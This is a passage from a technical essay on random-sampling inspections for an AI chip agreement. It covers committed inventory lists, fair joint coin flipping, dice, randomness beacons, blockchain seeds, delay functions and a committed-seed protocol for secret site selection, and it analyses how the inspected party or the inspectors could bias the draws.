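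Observers would be much more likely to find a duplicate if the state kept the same list for years, because they could compare each opened entry with all the earlier ones. After ten years and 20 draws, they would have about an 80 percent chance of having found one. But the state may issue a new list whenever it likes, for instance after moving missiles. If it does so before every draw, the chance after ten years is only 5 percent. Keeping one list would also give up some secrecy. Patton and Podvig say that ten years of demonstrations would disclose only 20 empty silos, but their procedure opens two entries each time, so the number could be as high as 40.

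Duplicates would be equally useful to a data center operator. In the example of the 200 missing chips, the operator could replace their entries with second entries for chips that are in the racks. The list would still match the declared total of 10,000. Inspectors who drew 150 entries would find every chip, and they would have only about a 4 percent chance of drawing both entries for the same one. If the list had kept the entries for the missing chips, the inspectors would have had a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of them.

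#### Time between the draw and the check

In Patton and Podvig's procedure, the draw takes place a day before the demonstration, which they believe leaves too little time to remove a missile. Yet they estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile takes several more, so both might be done within a day. Satellite images could show a crew working on the selected silo, but not an operator putting chips back into a rack.

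### Ruling out duplicates

If the items already have public names, the list can have one line for each name. The state in the example would publish 300 lines in the same order as the public list of silos, and each line would commit it to "empty" or "in use". Line 138 belongs to the 138th silo, so the state cannot enter a silo twice. The grid of Philippe and colleagues also prevents double entries, because each place has only one leaf.

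The state would also have to prove that at least 200 lines are marked "empty", which it could do with a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't reveal which ones. A state with 150 loaded silos would then have to mark 50 of them as empty. Inspectors would draw lines until they reached one marked "empty", and the state would have to show them that the silo was empty. Each such check would again have a 25 percent chance of exposing the fraud.

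| How the state hides 50 extra missiles | Chance of exposure in one demonstration | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats 50 empty silos and issues a new list every time | 0.25% | 5% |
| Repeats 50 empty silos and keeps the same list | 0.25% at first | About 80% |
| Marks 50 loaded silos as empty, with one line per silo and a proven total | 25% | More than 99% |

The drawback is that some draws select a line marked "in use" and reveal where a missile is. This would matter less for data centers, since the inspectorate already knows where the declared sites are.

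Serial numbers are usually not public, but listing them in strictly ascending order can also prevent a chip from being entered twice, because each number must be higher than the last. If inspectors may read the whole list, a computer can check the order in a moment.

A hidden list is harder to check. The operator should provide a zero-knowledge proof that every entry is higher than the one before. Perry and Zhukov's rules already include a similar check that the times in a warhead's history only move forward. If inspectors instead asked the operator to open each drawn entry together with the next one, the operator could join two sorted lists end to end, and inspectors would probably miss the one place that was out of order.

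### Items missing from the list

No commitment can show that a list is complete. If a state leaves out a data center, the root is still valid, all the proofs work and the draw never selects the missing site. The zero-knowledge proofs of Perry and Zhukov have the same limit, because they apply only to what the owner has entered. Perry and Zhukov expect the American and Russian warhead databases to be accurate, since a false record could make a state lose track of a warhead, and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistency. A data center operator has a weaker incentive to keep its list accurate. It needs good records to maintain its chips, but it could keep a second set for a hidden building at little risk.

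A commitment does help once somebody has a suspicion. Under the plan of Philippe and colleagues, the United States could give North Korea the coordinates of a suspicious location, and North Korea would have to open the leaf for that location. If the leaf described a site, inspectors could visit later and check the description. If it was empty, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. North Korea could not add the site after receiving the coordinates. Similarly, if a list of chips is sorted, an operator can prove that a serial number is absent by opening the two neighboring entries it would fall between.

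Inspectors can also pick a chip from the racks and ask for the 17 hashes that prove it was on the list. This exposes unlisted chips in rooms that inspectors enter, but not chips in a building that nobody has declared. Supply-chain records can provide evidence of those. If a manufacturer delivered 10,400 chips and the state's lists contain only 10,000, the inspectorate can ask about the other 400 before the draw.

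## Making a random number together with the inspected state

Once the list is final, the inspectorate and the inspected state can make the seed together, so that it is random as long as one of them is honest. If either side made the seed alone, the other would have to trust that it was random.

### Flipping a coin by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) showed how two people who distrust each other can flip a coin by telephone. In its example, Alice and Bob have just divorced and want to flip a coin for their car. Alice picks a secret number and sends Bob a value computed from it. The value does not tell Bob which of two types the number belongs to, so he guesses. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob checks that it produces the value she sent. The coin is heads if he guessed right.

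As a small example of how the value hides the number, suppose Alice picks 10, squares it, divides by 77 and sends Bob the remainder, 23. The numbers 32, 45 and 67 leave the same remainder. A standard calculation puts 10 and 67 in one type and 32 and 45 in the other, so Bob has an even chance of guessing the type of Alice's number. If Alice dislikes his guess, she might want to claim she picked 32. In Blum's scheme, the divisor has 160 digits and is the product of two primes that only Bob knows. Without the primes, Alice cannot feasibly find a number of the other type that leaves the same remainder.

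A hash function now does the same job more simply. For a draw, the two sides could proceed as follows:

1. They sign a statement that identifies the draw, the final list and the rule for selecting entries.
2. Each side privately picks a random number of 256 bits on its own equipment. It hashes the number together with its own name and the identifier of the draw, then signs and publishes the result. The number is long enough to serve as its own salt.
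3. Once both commitments are public, each side opens its own by revealing its number.
4. Each side checks the other's number against the commitment. The seed is the hash of the two numbers in an agreed order.

One honest side is enough to keep the draw fair. Suppose the two sides chose from a list of 40 entries by adding their numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 40. If the inspectorate picks its number at random from 0 to 39, every entry has exactly a one in 40 chance, whatever number the state chooses. Likewise, if the state picks at random, a dishonest inspectorate can't skew the draw. With the hash in step 4, a side that knows only its own number can't predict anything useful about the seed.

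Without commitments, whoever announces a number last can manipulate the result, as *PureLottery* (2024), a proposal for online lotteries, points out. Under the addition rule, the last side can pick the entry it wants. If the two numbers are hashed instead, it can still try different numbers until one gives an entry it wants.

Commitments can also fail if one side copies the other's. Suppose the state publishes the same commitment as the inspectorate, waits for the inspectorate to open it, and then reveals the same number. Under the addition rule, the sum is always even, so the draw never selects an odd-numbered entry. Some systems instead combine the numbers with XOR, which compares them bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ, so two identical numbers always give zero. The names in step 2 prevent this, because a copied commitment contains the inspectorate's name and the state cannot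 open it as its own.

### Refusing to open

The two sides can't open their numbers at exactly the same moment over a network. The side that opens second already knows both numbers, so it can compute the seed and refuse to open its own number if it dislikes the result (selective abort).

The blockchain Ethereum has this weakness. Participants contribute numbers in turn, and the system combines them with XOR to choose who will perform certain tasks later. According to *RANDAO-based RNG* (2024), the last participant can choose between two results by either contributing as usual or pretending to be absent.

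A choice between two results is worth a lot to a cheating operator. In the example of the 200 missing chips, one unpunished refusal raises its chance of escape from 4.8 percent to

1 − (1 − 0.048)² ≈ 9.4 percent.

Nine unpunished restarts give the state ten draws, so the figure is the 39 percent calculated earlier. The inspectorate cannot solve the problem by using its own number alone whenever the state refuses. The state could not predict the result from that number, but refusing would still give it a second chance, so the figure would again be 9.4 percent.

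#### Why cryptography cannot remove the problem

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that two parties cannot avoid some bias if the honest one has to produce a result even after the other quits. At every point in such a protocol, each side has a fallback, the result it would report if the other side quit then. Before they exchange any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so for a fair coin they agree only half the time. At the end they always agree, so some message in between must make agreement more likely.

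A cheating side can exploit that message. It follows the protocol until the message is due, then checks its own fallback. If it likes the result, it sends the message, which makes the other side's fallback more likely to match, and then quits. Otherwise, it quits without sending the message. Cleve proved that in a protocol with r rounds, some strategy of this kind changes the probability of heads by at least 1/(8r + 2). For 100 rounds, that is about 0.12 percentage points. Better encryption would not help, because the cheating side only chooses when to stop.

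More rounds reduce the bias. Cleve described a protocol in which the two sides flip many coins, one after another, and use the majority result. A side that quits can change at most one coin, which seldom decides the majority. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

More than twenty years later, Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, found a protocol whose bias shrinks as fast as Cleve's theorem allows. It works as if a trusted dealer secretly picked one of the r rounds. Before that round, each side receives random bits unrelated to the result, and from that round on, both receive the true result. If one side quits, the other reports the last bit it received. Quitting before the hidden round therefore only replaces one random result with another, and quitting after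 it changes nothing because the other side already has the true result. A cheating side gains only if it quits in the hidden round, which it has at most a 1 in r chance of doing.

The two sides replace the dealer with a joint computation that splits every bit into two shares, one for each side. Neither share reveals anything alone, so the sides must exchange shares to learn each bit. The full protocol also randomizes which side learns the true result first. This limits the bias to about 1/(4r), roughly twice Cleve's minimum.

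Moran and colleagues extended the protocol from coins to other kinds of random choices, with an error of at most about 1/(2r) for r rounds. With 100 rounds, this error would raise the operator's chance of escape in the chip draw from 4.8 percent to at most about 5.3 percent. But the joint computation at the start is complicated, and Moran and colleagues left a practical version as an open problem. Government officials would also find the protocol much harder to follow than two hashes.

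#### What an agreement can do about refusals

Quitting is easier to handle when the parties are states, because if the inspected state quits, the inspectorate can report a violation instead of having to produce a result. Blum's protocol has a similar remedy, in which both sides sign their messages, and if one claims never to have received an answer, a judge examines the signed messages and makes them finish. No court can force a state to reveal a number, but three rules in an agreement can make refusal pointless.

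Refusal counts as non-compliance. The consequences must be at least as serious as those of a failed inspection, because otherwise a state that expects inspectors to find missing chips will prefer to refuse. *PureLottery* draws the same conclusion for lotteries, where participants would have to pay a deposit as large as the prize, and calls such a deposit unrealistic in most cases. Instead of a cash deposit, an agreement could require inspectors to check every chip at the site after a refusal, and treat a refusal of that check as proof of a violation.

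**The inspected state reveals its number first, by a deadline.** It cannot yet compute the seed, so it cannot base a refusal on the result. The inspectorate then reveals last and could be tempted to abort, so separate safeguards are needed against that. In *Commit-Reveal²*, Lee and Gee (2025) instead propose a random order, using one round of commitments to decide the order of reveals in the next. With only two parties, however, the inspected state would still reveal last about half the time.

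**A restart needs a recorded cause.** Either side can safely postpone a draw before the first opening, because nobody knows the result yet. Blum's judge likewise issues a letter ending the protocol if the coin flips have not begun. After the first opening, both sides must finish. Each could leave a paper copy of its number in a sealed envelope beforehand, so a broken computer would not stop the draw. If a real emergency still forces a restart, inspectors should record what they saw and take a larger sample. Doubling the second sample to 300 chips would limit the operator's total chance of escape to 5.1 percent, even if it had faked the emergency.

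### Throwing dice

When both sides are in the same room, they can roll dice to produce the seed. Election officials in the United States do this when they choose which paper ballots to recount by hand. Cordero (2006), in *Election Audits*, argued that choosing ballots with software made it harder for the public to oversee the audit, and proposed familiar physical methods instead. Some officials disliked dice because they associated them with gambling.

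Several US states roll dice to make the random number for an election audit. In Georgia, twenty people each rolled a ten-sided die in May 2026 to make a 20-digit number, as Homan (2026) reported in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*. In Pennsylvania, ten officials took turns to do the same on a livestream that November, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Colorado also uses at least 20 digits, and the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) specifies that the digits follow the order of the rolls, so nobody can rearrange them afterwards.

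Each throw of a ten-sided die gives log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of randomness. Twenty throws give about 66 bits, or 10²⁰ possible seeds. That is plenty for a public draw, but much shorter seeds are dangerous, as Rescorla (2009) warned in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*. If the seed had only two digits, the operator could compute all 100 possible samples in advance. With 150 chips in each, about 2,200 of the 10,000 chips on the list would appear in none of them, and the operator could safely remove any 200 of those. With more digits, it could still remove the 200 chips that appear least often:

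| Digits the operator cannot predict | Possible samples | Approximate chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 95% |

Twenty digits would be too few for a commitment that must stay secret for long. At the speed of the gaming card mentioned earlier, 100,000 cards could try every possible value in about ten hours, and the operator of a large data center may have comparable hardware. Dice thrown in public don't have this problem, because nobody has to keep the result secret.

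#### Crooked dice

Cordero, Wagner and Dill proposed in 2006 that officials select each entry with a new throw of dice, using one die for each digit of the entry's number. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, criticize this method because a single dishonest thrower could bias the selection by swapping in a loaded die or putting a little glue on one side. If one die never shows less than five, entries whose numbers contain only smaller digits, such as 1,420, are never selected. Observers may miss the cheating even if they watch every throw.

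Hashing all the throws into one seed makes a crooked die much less useful to a cheater. If one of twenty dice always shows the same number, the other nineteen still give 63 bits of randomness. But a side that throws last and fully controls its dice can look at the other throws and choose digits that produce a sample harmless to it. So each side should bring its own dice, and both should throw at the same time, in clear containers.

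Calandrino and colleagues propose sealed envelopes instead. Each participant privately throws five ten-sided dice ten times, writes down the fifty digits and puts the sheet in a signed envelope, which goes into a transparent locked box. When everyone has done this, officials open the envelopes in front of observers and hash the digits together. Each sheet's fifty digits give 166 bits of randomness. Even if every die could show only three of its ten numbers, about 79 bits would remain.

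The envelopes act as commitments. Their advantage over published hashes is that somebody else opens them, so the writer can't refuse to open an envelope once it is in the box. A state could still seize the box, but it could hardly blame this on a computer failure. Both sides have to watch the box until the envelopes are opened, to make sure nobody reads or replaces a sheet.

Boulder County (2008) in Colorado used a smaller version for its election audit. Five people each threw three dice in private, wrote down the results on folded papers and brought them back to be opened together. The county pointed out that observers needed to trust only one of the five. But if the other four had colluded, they would have known twelve of the fifteen digits, leaving only 1,000 possible seeds. Each participant should therefore throw enough dice that their throws alone make the seed unpredictable, which takes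 20 throws.

### Adding more states

The inspectorate and the inspected state could also collude. If they agreed on both numbers in advance, they could pick a harmless sample and show everyone else a flawless transcript. Other members of the agreement can prevent this by contributing numbers too. Every contributor publishes a commitment, then they all reveal their numbers, and the seed is the hash of all the numbers. An observer then needs to trust only one contributor to know that nobody could predict the seed.

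More contributors also mean more chances to refuse. Suppose the draw leaves out any number that a state fails to open. Three colluding states that open last can compute the seed for every combination of openings and refusals, which gives them eight results to choose from. In the missing-chips example, this raises the operator's chance of escape to 33 percent. With five colluding states and 32 results, the chance is 79 percent. A refusal by any contributor should therefore stop the draw and count as a violation by that state.

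A group of states can also complete the draw when one refuses to open its commitment, provided most of them are honest. In a group of five, after all the commitments are published, each state could split its number into five shares and give one to every member. Any three shares are enough to recover the number, and two reveal nothing about it. If one state refuses to open, three others can use their shares to recover its number. The protocol must include a way to check the shares, since a state could otherwise hand out useless ones. Three colluding states could also compute the seed early, though they could no longer change their own numbers.

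Cleve showed that this protection ends when half the parties are dishonest. If the parties are divided into two groups of equal size, each group can act as one side in the two-party protocol, so the earlier theorem applies. Hiding the decisive round does not extend easily to larger groups because, as Moran and colleagues explain, members of a coalition can run the protocol among themselves and get a good idea of which round matters. Beimel, Omri and Orlov, in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, note that for over two decades the best known protocols had a bias of t/√r, where t is the number of dishonest parties.

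Another remedy is to add a number that does not exist until everyone has revealed their secret numbers. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a lottery that combines the players' secret numbers with a later value from a blockchain. A player who refuses to reveal their number then cannot know whether refusing will help them, unless they can influence the later value.

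### Why this works better for chips than for sites

Both sides learn the seed at about the same time, and anyone with the seed and the list can compute the result. This is acceptable for chips because the inspectors are already in the building.

For sites, the same openness would let the operator prepare while the inspectors travel. The two sides can't delay the draw until the inspectors arrive, because the draw decides which sites they visit. An inspectorate could station a team outside each of the 40 sites before the draw, but it would lose most of the savings from sampling. A refusal would also do more damage. In the example with two cheating sites, a state that could see the four selected sites and demand one new draw would cut the chance that inspectors visit either cheating site from 19 percent to below 4 percent.

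Blum's original protocol comes closer to what a site draw needs. After Bob has guessed, only Alice knows whether he was right, and she can prove the result to him later. If the inspectorate plays Alice and the state plays Bob, the inspectorate gets a random number that it could not choose and that the state does not yet know.

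## Using a public randomness beacon

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes signed, timestamped random numbers, called pulses, at fixed intervals. If the seed comes from a beacon, neither the inspectorate nor the inspected state has to supply a number, so neither can stop the draw by refusing to reveal one. Outsiders can also look up the pulse years later and recompute the draw, whereas they couldn't rule out collusion if the two sides had made the number together.

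*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão et al., 2019) suggests that an auditor could use a beacon to choose a random sample of a company's products to test, which resembles chip inspections. Kelsey and colleagues work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which started its beacon project in 2011, after the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that public random numbers would be useful for auditing voting machines.

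Users of a beacon have to trust whoever runs it. An agreement should therefore establish who could learn a pulse early, who could influence it and what happens if it never appears.

### Beacons run by one institution

NIST's beacon publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. The Universidad de Chile and Inmetro, Brazil's metrology institute, have built compatible beacons. In the format that Kelsey and colleagues describe, the operator makes each pulse in five steps:

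1. It hashes the outputs of at least two random number generators into a new local value, which stays secret until the next pulse.
2. It puts the hash of this value into the pulse as a commitment and reveals the local value to which the previous pulse committed it.
3. It adds the time, a sequence number and the outputs of the previous pulse and some older ones.
4. It signs all of this with a key, preferably one locked inside a separate hardware module.
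5. It hashes everything, including the signature. The result is the output value, which most users take as their random number.

The links to older pulses protect the archive. A user needs fewer than 200 pulses to check that two pulses 50 years apart belong to the same chain. But an attacker with the signing key and control of the database could rewrite the chain from any point onward, and only users who had kept old copies would notice. So both sides should save the pulse they use.

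Even an honest operator's software has each local value at least a minute before release. Malicious software could bypass the generators and encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The results would look random to everyone else, but anyone with the key could predict every future local value. An insider with the key who could also request signatures early could compute complete pulses in advance. As a partial remedy, Kelsey and colleagues propose regularly adding an outside value that nobody knows beforehand, such as another beacon's output, so that nobody can compute later pulses before that value appears.

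A dishonest beacon operator cannot choose the output directly, because it is a hash, but it can generate many signatures and publish the pulse whose output it prefers, which is called grinding. Kelsey and colleagues consider hardware that makes about a million signatures a minute, enough to force the last twenty bits of the output to zero. Rigging an inspection draw would take far fewer signatures. In the example of the 200 missing chips, about one sample in 20 contains none of them. At one signature a second, the operator would have a 95 percent chance of finding a pulse that selects such a sample within a minute. Kelsey and colleagues suggest forcing a delay between signatures, but to protect this draw the delay would have to be almost as long as the interval between pulses.

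### Why a state may reject a rival's beacon

NIST and the export-control agency BIS both belong to the US Department of Commerce, so a government that faces American inspectors is unlikely to accept random numbers from NIST. Patton and Podvig chose the Chilean beacon for their missile silo example because it would be neutral in most disputes. The beacon's sources include signals from Chile's seismological center and data from Santiago's public transport. But a neutral operator can still be hacked, and both sides of an AI agreement would have capable intelligence services.

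Numbers chosen honestly still arouse suspicion if nobody can explain where they came from. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of the internet uses for encryption and signatures. Two engineers at the US National Security Agency had generated the seeds for these curves, but years later nobody could remember how. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, recounts that some people grew skeptical. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that researchers at Anthropic discovered in October 2026 that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the time of day and date in 1997–98.

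The explanation was reassuring, but it came 26 years after publication and is incomplete. The method produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the selection. An unexplained selection would be unacceptable in a draw for inspection, because a free choice between two seeds would nearly double an operator's chance of avoiding it. The generator would also be unsuitable, because a computer can quickly try all 63 million seconds in a two-year period.

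### A beacon with many operators

The drand beacon spreads trust among its operators. According to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, there are 15 independent organizations, which call themselves the League of Entropy. The League's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* lists the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the Universidad de Chile among the founders. A draw that combines drand with the Chilean beacon therefore relies on the Universidad de Chile twice, though the university is only one of many operators in drand.

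The members jointly create a signing key, but each only ever holds a share of it. For every pulse, each member uses its share to make a partial signature, and anyone can combine a set number of these, called the threshold, into one signature. The hash of that signature is the random number. drand uses BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham) signatures, which allow only one valid signature for each message. The result is therefore the same whichever members take part, so they cannot influence it by trying different combinations of partial signatures.

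The members could still learn pulses early. On quicknet, a drand chain with a pulse every three seconds, members sign only the pulse's number, so the key determines all future pulses. A group that reaches the threshold could compute the pulse for any date years ahead. An earlier chain, fastnet, had 21 nodes (the members' servers) and a threshold of 11. Members can redistribute the shares without changing the key, so former members who had kept enough old shares could also recover the key.

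The members also depend on the same software. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw that one of them found in February 2025 in a version released the previous June. The flaw would have let a rogue operator accept changes on the other members' behalf, remove those members one by one and recover the whole key. The developers issued a new version the day after the discovery. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on any major installation, because many people would have noticed at once.

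With 21 nodes and a threshold of 11, an outage stops the pulses only if at least 11 nodes fail at the same time. The League can also choose to end a chain. In 2023 it voted to shut down fastnet, only months after launch, because the chain's signatures did not follow the technical standard, according to Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*. An agreement that had named a fastnet pulse for a later year would have had no seed.

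States could also run the open-source drand software themselves. If two rival blocs and a group of neutral states each ran five nodes, with a threshold of eight, either bloc would need help from three neutral nodes to learn a pulse early or to block one.

### Quantum measurements and public lotteries

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), which NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder launched in 2025, gets its numbers from a Bell test, as IEEE Spectrum explains. A source sends pairs of linked photons to two separate stations. Each station chooses its measurement too late for a signal to reach the other before it measures. If the results match more closely than any prearranged instructions would allow, nobody can have fixed them all in advance. In its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, producing about one pulse every eight minutes. Linked hash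 chains at several institutions record how the beacon turns the measurements into 512 random bits.

The Bell test's guarantee is strongest for the people who run the experiment. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* calls it "internal assurance". A distant government receives only data, and a computer could generate data with the same statistics. NIST's role would also raise the same political objection as its own beacon.

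Lotteries are easier for the public to understand. Patton and Podvig suggest EuroMillions, which a multinational consortium runs under close regulation. The consortium broadcasts the draw twice a week, and each member publishes and keeps the results. The five main numbers and two stars allow about 140 million combinations, or 27 bits. That is enough for a public draw of chips, although an agreement must specify whether to write the numbers in the order drawn or in ascending order. Nobody knows the result before the draw unless an insider has tampered with the machine. If the lottery postpones a draw, the next is several days away, so a lottery is better suited to scheduled selections than to those made while inspectors wait in a building.

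### Which beacons are running

It is uncertain whether all these beacons were still running in late 2026. The most recent evidence is for drand. The League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* reported all systems operational on 28 February 2026, with no downtime in the previous 90 days, and the funding site Karma lists maintenance plans for drand through the last quarter of 2026. NIST still labels its beacon a beta version, and Kelsey and colleagues had not finalized their format by January 2025.

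| Beacon | Operator | Latest dated sign of operation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | US government institute | February 2025, when NIST last updated its description |
| Random UChile | Universidad de Chile | June 2025, when Patton and Podvig used a pulse |
| Inmetro | Brazilian metrology institute | 2025, when Patton and Podvig listed it |
| drand | 15 organizations | February 2026, on the League of Entropy's status page |
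| CURBy | University of Colorado Boulder and NIST | 2025, the year of its launch |

An agreement should therefore test its chosen beacon for several months before relying on it.

### Blockchain values

Blockchains also produce numbers that anyone can look up, and thousands of computers keep copies. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions, and the hash of that block can serve as a seed. The winning miner's operator sees the hash first and can discard the block if they dislike the result, but they then give up a reward of 3.125 bitcoins.

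Suppose a miner with a share a of Bitcoin's computing power colludes with the operator in the example of the 200 missing chips. It discards its own blocks whenever they produce a harmful sample. If p is the operator's normal chance of escape, 4.8 percent, the new chance is

p / (1 − a(1 − p)).

With a fifth of the computing power, the chance rises to about 6 percent. If the operator could bribe every miner, the miners would discard about 20 blocks on average before a harmless one appeared. They would lose about 62 bitcoins in rewards, which a state could easily pay. But Bitcoin normally adds a block every ten minutes, so the resulting gap of more than three hours would be conspicuous.

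On Ethereum, a participant with the last turn can influence the result by skipping it, and one with the last three turns can choose among eight results. A participant with a fifth of the stake, the money that determines how often it gets a turn, would raise the operator's chance of escape to about 6 percent on average. The figures for both blockchains are calculated gains from simple strategies, not measurements of actual cheating. Computers also miss turns because of ordinary faults, so an observer cannot infer manipulation from a single missed turn.

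Both networks occasionally replace their newest block with a competing one. The rule for a draw should therefore specify the block by its number and require that several more blocks follow it before it is used.

### Combining several beacons

Hashing several pulses together does not protect the draw if a dishonest operator publishes last, even if the other beacons are honest. Suppose the seed is the hash of the noon pulses from Chile, Brazil and drand, and either Chile or Brazil, whose beacons each have a single operator, publishes two seconds late. The late operator already knows the other pulses, so it can try versions of its own until the combined seed gives a harmless sample, which takes about 20 attempts.

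Naming a drand pulse due a few minutes after the other beacons' pulses would help. The other operators will already have published, so they cannot choose their pulses in response to drand's, and drand's members cannot try many values and pick the one they prefer. The scheme would still fail if enough drand members leaked their pulse to another operator before that operator published.

Kelsey and colleagues use the commitments in the pulses instead. At noon each beacon publishes a pulse that commits it to a local value, and users must collect all these pulses within 45 seconds. At 12:01 the beacons reveal the values. The seed is the hash of the noon outputs, the revealed values and a statement of the rules. A beacon that reveals a different value leaves public evidence of cheating.

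However, an operator that sees the other values first can claim a power failure and reveal nothing. Users then have to abandon the attempt, which gives the operator a second chance, just as when a state refuses to open its number.

### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function makes the seed available only after everyone has contributed. It is a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so more computers do not speed it up. Anyone can check the result quickly.

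Most designs repeatedly square a number and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For example, if the divisor is 77 and the starting number is 3, the results are 9, 4, 16 and 25. Real calculations use far larger numbers and many more steps. Anyone who knew the divisor's prime factors could take a shortcut, so nobody can be allowed to know them. The blockchain Chia avoids this problem by using class groups, a mathematical structure with no secret factors, according to a16z crypto's *Public randomness and randomness beacons*.

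Suppose the beacons must publish by 12:01, and their combined value then goes through a 30-minute calculation. A dishonest operator that sees the other pulses at noon has one minute to publish, replace or withhold its own. Testing one candidate takes 30 minutes, as does testing a thousand at once on separate computers, so the operator must act before it can learn which choice would help.

The delay must allow for faster hardware. If the dishonest operator's machine is five times as fast, it needs six minutes for the calculation, still well over the one minute available. In general, the delay divided by the largest plausible speed advantage must exceed the time allowed for contributions.

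According to a16z crypto, Lenstra and Wesolowski proposed a design of this kind, UNICORN, in 2015. With a delay function, the inspectorate, the inspected state and anyone else could publish numbers openly before the deadline, without first committing to them. One honest contribution that nobody could predict would be enough to make the draw unpredictable.

But faster hardware also lets one side learn the seed before the other. In the example, an AI data center's operator might learn it after six minutes, while the inspectors would wait 30. For a chip draw, the list must be final and the doors must be under watch before the calculation begins.

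### Rules for naming a pulse

Kelsey and colleagues advise users to write every choice into one statement and publish the statement's hash before the pulse appears. The seed is then the hash of that published hash together with the pulse. Their advice leads to four rules for inspections.

**The rules for the draw should name the source and the exact pulse in advance.** Quicknet emits 28,800 pulses a day, and an operator that could choose one afterwards would need to search only about a minute's worth to find a harmless sample. drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) gives the chain's hash (beginning 52db9ba7), starting time and three-second interval, which are needed to identify a pulse. If the first pulse is number 1, the pulse at noon UTC on 1 March 2027 is number 37,033,012. Kelsey and colleagues recommend noon as the default, preferably on the first day of the month, and ask users to explain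 any other choice.

**Every other input should be fixed before the pulse.** The statement should include the root of the committed list, the number of entries, the sample size and the hash of the selection program. The program must always give the same result from the same inputs. The list should close before anyone could plausibly know the pulse. For a scheduled draw, closing it a day ahead is prudent, but that would not protect against a coalition that held drand's key.

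The agreement should name a fallback source of randomness, to be used only if it is confirmed that the beacon never made the pulse. The fallback should come from a different operator at a stated later time. If the pulse exists but users cannot download it, for example because the beacon's website has failed, the parties should wait for it. Insiders may already know the pulse, and switching to another source would let them discard an unwelcome result.

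Both sides should run the program on an old pulse and compare results before they sign, to catch mistakes in the agreement. In one example from Kelsey and colleagues, the statement names the noon pulse of 22 February 2019, but the formula uses the noon pulse of 4 July 2018. In a real agreement, such a mistake would let each side claim a different seed.

### Why a public pulse cannot hide a site

For site draws, a beacon has the same drawback as a number the two sides generate together. The state can compute the site from the public pulse and the list it wrote, so it learns the destination as soon as the inspectorate does. Neither better random numbers nor a delay function fixes this. A site draw needs an input the state does not have, such as a secret key that the inspectorate commits to before the pulse appears.

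## Drawing a site in secret and proving the draw later

In 2012 the computer scientist Ed Felten described how airport security could pick passengers for extra screening at random and let the public check the selection at the end of the day (Boing Boing, *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint*, 2012). The security agency commits to a secret random number before the checkpoint opens, then obtains a second random number. The first number makes the selection unpredictable, and the second makes it random (Varma, *Accountable algorithms*).

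A site draw can work the same way. The inspectorate holds a secret that the state does not know, and the state or a beacon adds a number that the inspectorate cannot choose. Only the inspectorate can then compute which site was drawn, and it reveals its secret at the site's gate.

### The committed-seed protocol

The agreement divides the year into numbered slots, each with room for one inspection. For each slot i, the two sides take five steps:

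1. The inspectorate picks a secret kᵢ of 256 random bits and publishes the commitment Cᵢ = H(i, kᵢ), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. It does this for every slot before the year begins.
2. The state numbers its n sites from 0 to n − 1 and signs the list. L is the hash of the signed list.
3. The state publishes a random number rᵢ. Alternatively, the agreement names a future beacon pulse to serve as rᵢ.
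4. The inspectorate computes xᵢ = HMAC(kᵢ; i, L, rᵢ) and sends a team to site number xᵢ mod n, the remainder when xᵢ is divided by n.
5. On arrival, the team hands over kᵢ. The state checks it against Cᵢ and repeats the calculation in step 4.

HMAC is a standard keyed hash. It mixes a secret key into the data, so nobody without the key can predict the result.

For 40 sites and 12 monthly slots, the inspectorate publishes 12 commitments of 64 characters each in December. In late February the state signs its list for the March slot and publishes r₃. The inspectorate then computes x₃, a number of up to 78 digits. If dividing x₃ by 40 leaves a remainder of 25, the team arrives at site 25 on 14 March and hands over k₃, which a laptop can check in well under a second. The secrets for April to December stay sealed.

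If the guards dispute the calculation, they should still let the team in, because a delay could give the operator time to move the chips. Anyone can settle the dispute later from the published values.

One honest side is enough to keep the draw fair, as when the two sides generate a random number together. The state gains nothing by withholding r₃, since it cannot compute the result either way. The agreement can name a later beacon pulse to use if the state misses its deadline.

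The slot number ties each secret to one slot. Without it, an inspectorate with 12 unopened secrets could use whichever one led to the site it wanted. That would raise its chance of reaching one particular site from 2.5 percent to 26 percent.

The state could supply all 12 random numbers in December, but the inspectorate would then have to keep a year's destinations secret, much as the OPCW does with its annual draw. If the state supplies r₃ only in late February, nobody can know the March destination before then.

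### What goes wrong in a different order

Only the first two steps can safely change places, because nobody can compute the result until step 3. Any other change of order lets one side cheat:

| Change of order | Who can cheat | How |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate commits after rᵢ is public | Inspectorate | It tries secrets until one selects the site it wants, which takes about 40 attempts |
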